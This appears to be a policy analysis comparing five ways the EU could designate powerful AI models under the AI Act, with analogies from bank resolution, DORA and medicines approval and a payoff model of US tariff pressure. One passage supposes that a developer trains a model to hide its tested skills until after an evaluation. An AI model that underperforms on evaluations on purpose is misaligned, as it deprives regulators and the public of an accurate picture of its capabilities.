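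The European Commission set the criteria for designation in its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024), but it does not choose the companies. Under *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (Springlex, 2022), the agencies "shall" designate critical suppliers on the recommendation of a separate forum. An AI agency could work the same way, with the scientific panel making the recommendations.

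The agencies designated three of America's largest technology companies under DORA in the same month that the US commerce secretary was demanding changes to Europe's digital rules. Washington does not appear to have publicly threatened tariffs over the designations. But DORA was a mild test of whether designation can withstand trade pressure, because oversight under it mostly leads to recommendations, while the AI Act allows fines of 3% of worldwide turnover. The designations were also unlikely to be disputed, because hardly anyone doubts that banks rely on Amazon's servers.

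The main objection to an agency is that voters cannot remove the people who run it, even if their decision leads to thousands of car workers losing their jobs. The best reply is that voters would still control the criteria through the lawmakers who write them. If Europeans decided the duties weren't worth a trade war, the Parliament and member governments could narrow the law for every company, as they did for L-Bank and other development banks.

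### A recommendation the Commission must follow or publicly reject

Under one arrangement, the scientific panel would publish a recommendation to designate a model, and the Commission would have, say, 30 days to designate it or publish its reasons for refusing. The Commission would still make the decision, so the Meroni doctrine, which limits the delegation of discretionary powers, poses no problem.

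The EU approves many medicines in much the same way. Experts at the European Medicines Agency assess a drug, and the Commission decides whether to allow it on the market. The Commission very rarely departs from the agency's opinion, and a 2004 law requires it to explain in detail any draft decision that does so.

The weakness is that the Commission can delay a decision. In November 2024 the agency recommended approving lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In January 2025 the Commission asked whether new safety information changed that opinion. The agency said it did not, and the Commission approved the drug in April. The question may have been reasonable, but a Commission that feared tariffs could ask a similar one to delay designating an AI model.

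Lawmakers could limit the Commission to one request for more information and have the recommendation published on the first day, so that everyone could see a missed deadline. The Commission could introduce part of this arrangement itself, since its 2025 regulation already governs what happens to the panel's alerts. A published refusal would give the European Parliament grounds to question commissioners, although it is unclear whether anyone could challenge the refusal in court.

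### An expert decision that stands unless politicians object

The SRB works to much shorter deadlines, because a failing bank may run out of money overnight. Under the 2014 regulation (available on EUR-Lex), the ECB normally has to find first that the bank is failing or likely to fail. If it does not, the SRB can announce that it intends to make the finding itself, and may do so if the ECB still has not acted after three days.

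The SRB then adopts a plan, for instance to sell the bank, and sends it to the Commission.

| Time after the SRB sends the plan | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours | The Commission can ask the member governments to object that the plan is not in the public interest, or to decide on a large change in how much money it uses from the banks' rescue fund |
| Within 24 hours | The Commission endorses the plan or objects to its discretionary parts; the governments vote by simple majority on anything the Commission has put to them |
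| Up to 8 hours after an objection or a change in the amount | The SRB revises the plan to fit the reasons given |

Anyone who objects must give reasons. If the governments object on public-interest grounds, the bank goes through national insolvency instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/808* (2026) has since amended the rules on early intervention, the conditions for resolution and funding.

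In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB) adopted a plan for the Spanish bank Banco Popular, and the Commission endorsed it the same day. The EU's General Court later upheld both decisions, according to *SRB statement on EU Court judgments*. As of November 2023, the SRB had last used the procedure in 2022, on two Balkan units of Russia's Sberbank, as Euronews reported. The procedure is therefore fast and legally sound, but a few cases are weak evidence of how politicians would behave if they badly wanted to stop a decision.

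Pressure could also shift to the experts. Later in June 2017 the SRB decided that intervening in two banks in Italy's Veneto region was not in the public interest. Italy wound them up under its own law and spent almost €5 billion of public cash, which spared many bondholders from losses. Critics suspected that the SRB had accommodated the Italian government, but its decision was defensible because the banks were small.

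For AI, an expert panel outside the Commission would designate the model, and its decision would take effect unless the Commission objected publicly within, say, ten working days. However, in 2024 the Court of Justice held that the Single Resolution Board's plans bind nobody until the Commission endorses them, and that the Commission must defend them in court. The panel's decision therefore probably could not take effect if the Commission merely stayed silent.

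The best solution may be to put the expert board inside the Commission. The ECB has a similar arrangement for bank supervision. Its Supervisory Board sends draft decisions to the Governing Council, and a draft counts as adopted unless the Council objects within a period of at most ten working days. Both bodies belong to the ECB, so no outside agency receives any power. The Commission's written procedure is already similar, except that any commissioner can suspend it in private for as long as the president allows.

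### Automatic designation on a test result

The law could also designate every model that reaches a set score in an official evaluation, leaving the Commission only the power to grant exemptions. The AI Act already works this way for training compute, and the Commission can add benchmarks to the Act without a new law.

American bank regulators have had a similar system since 1991. As a bank's capital falls, they must impose stricter limits on it. If the bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally take it over within 90 days. They can try something else only if the deposit insurer agrees and they record why it would work better. Congress introduced these rules because regulators had been too patient with failing savings banks in the 1980s, often under pressure from politicians.

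The system's record shows that its effectiveness depends heavily on how a bank's condition is measured. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the system had not prevented large losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 crisis, partly because a bank's capital often falls only once the bank is already in serious trouble. Silicon Valley Bank officially counted as well capitalised until just before it collapsed in March 2023.

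An AI test could fail in the same way. A developer could train a model to avoid the tested skills until after the evaluation, or the model could be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test. The American model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations might also have millions of users but mediocre scores. Defenders can reply that evaluators could keep their questions secret and replace them often, and that even a test with known faults is harder to influence than an official's judgment. This reply is convincing for capabilities that evaluators can measure well, such as finding software vulnerabilities, but less so for effects on society.

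### The Commission with an internal barrier

The smallest change would leave the decision with the Commission but separate its trade staff from its enforcement staff. The AI Office would not consult the trade department about a designation, and trade negotiators could not discuss open cases with foreign governments.

EU law already requires such separation elsewhere. The ECB must keep its supervisory staff separate from its monetary policy staff. The SRB regulation requires EU institutions to organise their work on failing banks so that it stays independent, and to publish how they have done so. A similar duty for AI would at least make the Commission explain who sees a draft designation.

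But officials can read a tariff threat that the American president has posted online without hearing about it from the trade department. The barrier also wouldn't apply in the college, where the trade commissioner has a vote. The commissioner, not the trade department's staff, suspended the fine on Google.

Supporters can reply that the Commission could introduce a barrier within weeks. It would also stop less visible influence, in which a negotiator promises to "look into" a case and enforcement staff hear about it. Extending the stricter rule on suspensions to AI designations would partly close the gap at the college.

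### Measures that support any of them

A levy on all providers of general-purpose models would give the experts money that a hostile government could not easily cut. The SRB already charges banks whether or not they are in trouble. Under DORA only the designated companies pay, which may give the agencies a motive to designate more of them.

Fixed terms matter most where experts make the decision. The Single Resolution Board's full-time members serve five years and normally cannot serve again, so they have little to gain from pleasing the Commission. The scientific panel's renewable two-year terms are tolerable for advisers but would be a serious weakness if the members' votes were binding.

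Publishing votes helps outsiders see whether a decision was close, but naming the voters could expose them to punishment. The ECB does not say how each governor voted on interest rates, partly to protect them from pressure at home. An AI panel has a similar problem with pressure from abroad, such as American visa bans. The panel could publish the number of votes on each side and all the arguments, and release the names several years later.

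A public log of contacts has fewer drawbacks. Senior Commission officials already publish their meetings with lobbyists, but those rules do not cover foreign diplomats. An email like the one from the US Justice Department about Google's fine should appear in the log within days, so that disclosure does not depend on a leak.

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules, such as a waiting period before and after working for a developer, could close the gaps in the panel's current rules. Fewer outside testers would then qualify, so the authority also needs to train its own. In-house testing is expensive because testers need computing power and salaries that compete with the industry's. But without it, officials under any of the five arrangements could end up relying on figures that the company or its rivals had chosen.

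Scheduled review keeps designations from staying in force after the reasons for them have gone. ESMA had to review each short-selling measure every three months. AI designations could lapse after a year unless the authority renewed them based on new test results. Under the present Commission model, though, automatic lapse would be risky because a foreign government could end a designation just by preventing its renewal.

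### The American model under a tariff threat

Suppose the scientific panel finds on 1 March that the American model matches the most advanced ones. Two days later, the US president threatens tariffs on European cars if the EU designates the model. The invented numbers from earlier still apply. Designation would avert further harm worth 12, and publicly overruling the experts would harm politicians by 10. Missing a published deadline would harm them by only 2, since they could say they were still studying the case.

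| Arrangement | Who can delay the designation | Who must explain | What the public sees | Loss a foreign government must threaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | The agency | The agency, if it designates the model | The decision and reasons, or nothing if the agency drops the case | Enough to change the law |
| Follow or reject | The Commission | The Commission, if it refuses | The recommendation, then a designation, a refusal or a missed deadline | More than 14 |
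| Expert decision with time to object | The college, until the deadline | Anyone who objects | The experts' decision and any objection | More than 22 |
| Automatic designation | Whoever runs the test | The Commission, if it grants an exemption | The score and any exemption | More than 22 |
| Commission with a barrier | Any commissioner | Nobody, outside the Commission | Possibly nothing | More than 12 |

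The figures for the last four arrangements come from the same calculation. If the tariffs would cost 20, designating the model leaves Europe 8 worse off. A commissioner who can stop the designation quietly will do so, because doing nothing carries no penalty. Under the follow-or-reject rule, the Commission would miss the deadline, because it would lose 2 instead of 8. Under the expert decision, missing the deadline would let the designation stand and objecting publicly would lose it 10, so the Commission would accept the loss of 8. The Commission could therefore sensibly choose differently under each arrangement, even with the same model, experts and tariffs.

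The threshold of 22 for automatic designation holds only if nobody interferes with the test. If the president makes the threat before the test, officials could postpone it, citing technical reasons, and the threshold would fall back towards 12. To prevent this, the law would have to set a date for the test and let a second laboratory run it if the first did not.

An agency has nobody to weigh the tariffs, which helps it resist trade pressure but could also lead it to disregard serious economic harm. Politicians could stop it only by changing the law, and by then the tariffs might have been in force for a year.

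### When the experts are wrong

Now suppose the panel has made a mistake. Questions from its main benchmark had leaked into the model's training data, and the model is actually mediocre. Thirty-one experts have voted for an alert, and nobody has threatened tariffs.

The follow-or-reject rule deals with this best. The developer tells the Commission about the leak, the AI Office repeats the test with new questions, and the Commission publishes the lower score as its reason for refusing. The developer never has to carry out the duties, and the panel learns publicly that its benchmark is faulty.

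The present Commission would probably reach the same result, with or without a barrier, by closing the alert. But it would not have to tell the public why, so other authorities might keep using the faulty benchmark, and nobody outside the Commission could be sure that the benchmark was the real reason for the closure.

An agency would have to correct its own mistakes. It would hear the developer before deciding, but the officials judging the complaint might be the ones who recommended the designation. The EU's financial agencies reduce this problem with a shared Board of Appeal, which can send a decision back to them. A developer that still objected would have to go to court, where even ByteDance's fast-track case took eight months.

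A time limit on objections helps against tariff pressure but makes mistakes harder to catch. Nobody could repeat a serious evaluation in 24 hours. Ten working days might be enough if the developer had already seen the evidence, so the hearing would have to come before the experts' decision. If the Commission missed the error and endorsed the designation, the 2024 ruling suggests it would itself have to defend the experts' reasoning in court.

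If designation were automatic, a leak of test questions could cause many models to be designated by mistake, because every model trained on those questions would score higher. Once somebody found the leak, a single new test could clear all of those models, but the exemption power would have to allow the duties to be suspended quickly in the meantime.

The power to reject expert alerts therefore lets the Commission correct mistakes, but also lets it give in to trade pressure. Suppose 90 of 100 alerts are right and 10 are wrong. The Commission catches 6 of the 10 mistakes, but when tariffs threaten it also rejects 15 sound alerts. The power is then worthwhile only if wrongly designating a harmless model does more than two and a half times as much damage as missing a dangerous one. Lawmakers could improve this ratio by letting the Commission reject alerts only for faults in the evidence, such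 as the leak, and not because of tariffs.

### How the five compare

The table rates how well each arrangement would resist the four distortions. "E" marks ratings based mainly on evidence, often from banking or medicines, and "R" marks those based mainly on reasoning.

| Arrangement | Domestic political direction | Trade threats | Capture | Arbitrary decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | Strong (E) | Strong (R) | Moderate (R) | Moderate (R) |
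| Follow or reject | Moderate (E) | Weak (R) | Moderate (R) | Strong (R) |
| Expert decision with time to object | Moderate (R) | Moderate (R) | Moderate (R) | Moderate (R) |
| Automatic designation | Strong (E) | Moderate (R) | Weak (R) | Moderate (E) |
| Commission with a barrier | Moderate (E) | Weak (E) | Weak (R) | Moderate (E) |

Only seven of the 20 ratings rest on evidence, and four of those concern domestic politics. The agency's rating draws on the studies of central banks and bank supervisors, which show correlation more clearly than causation. The rating for automatic designation draws on L-Bank, whose lobbying could not succeed until lawmakers changed the law. The Commission resisted France and Germany over Siemens and Alstom, but its trade commissioner delayed the Google fine, so the Commission gets a lower rating for trade threats.

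None of the ratings for capture rests on evidence. Automatic designation gets a low rating because a company that influenced the choice of test would influence every later decision, and few outsiders would understand how. Designation by an agency gets a higher one because the agency could change its mind about a single model. Someone who trusts technical standards bodies more than officials might reverse these two ratings.

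Proposals for AI regulators have seldom gone into this much detail. The European Parliament's 2023 plan for a separate AI Office was mostly about advice and coordination. That year, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced models, with conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. Their short framework did not specify who would settle doubtful cases or by when.

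Lawmakers could also combine a published test with an expert board. The test would designate models whose capabilities evaluators can measure, probably including the American one. The board would decide on the rest, such as a weaker model with an enormous number of users, and the Commission would have ten working days to object. The experts would have fewer cases to judge, and they could still designate a model that its developer had trained to fail the test.
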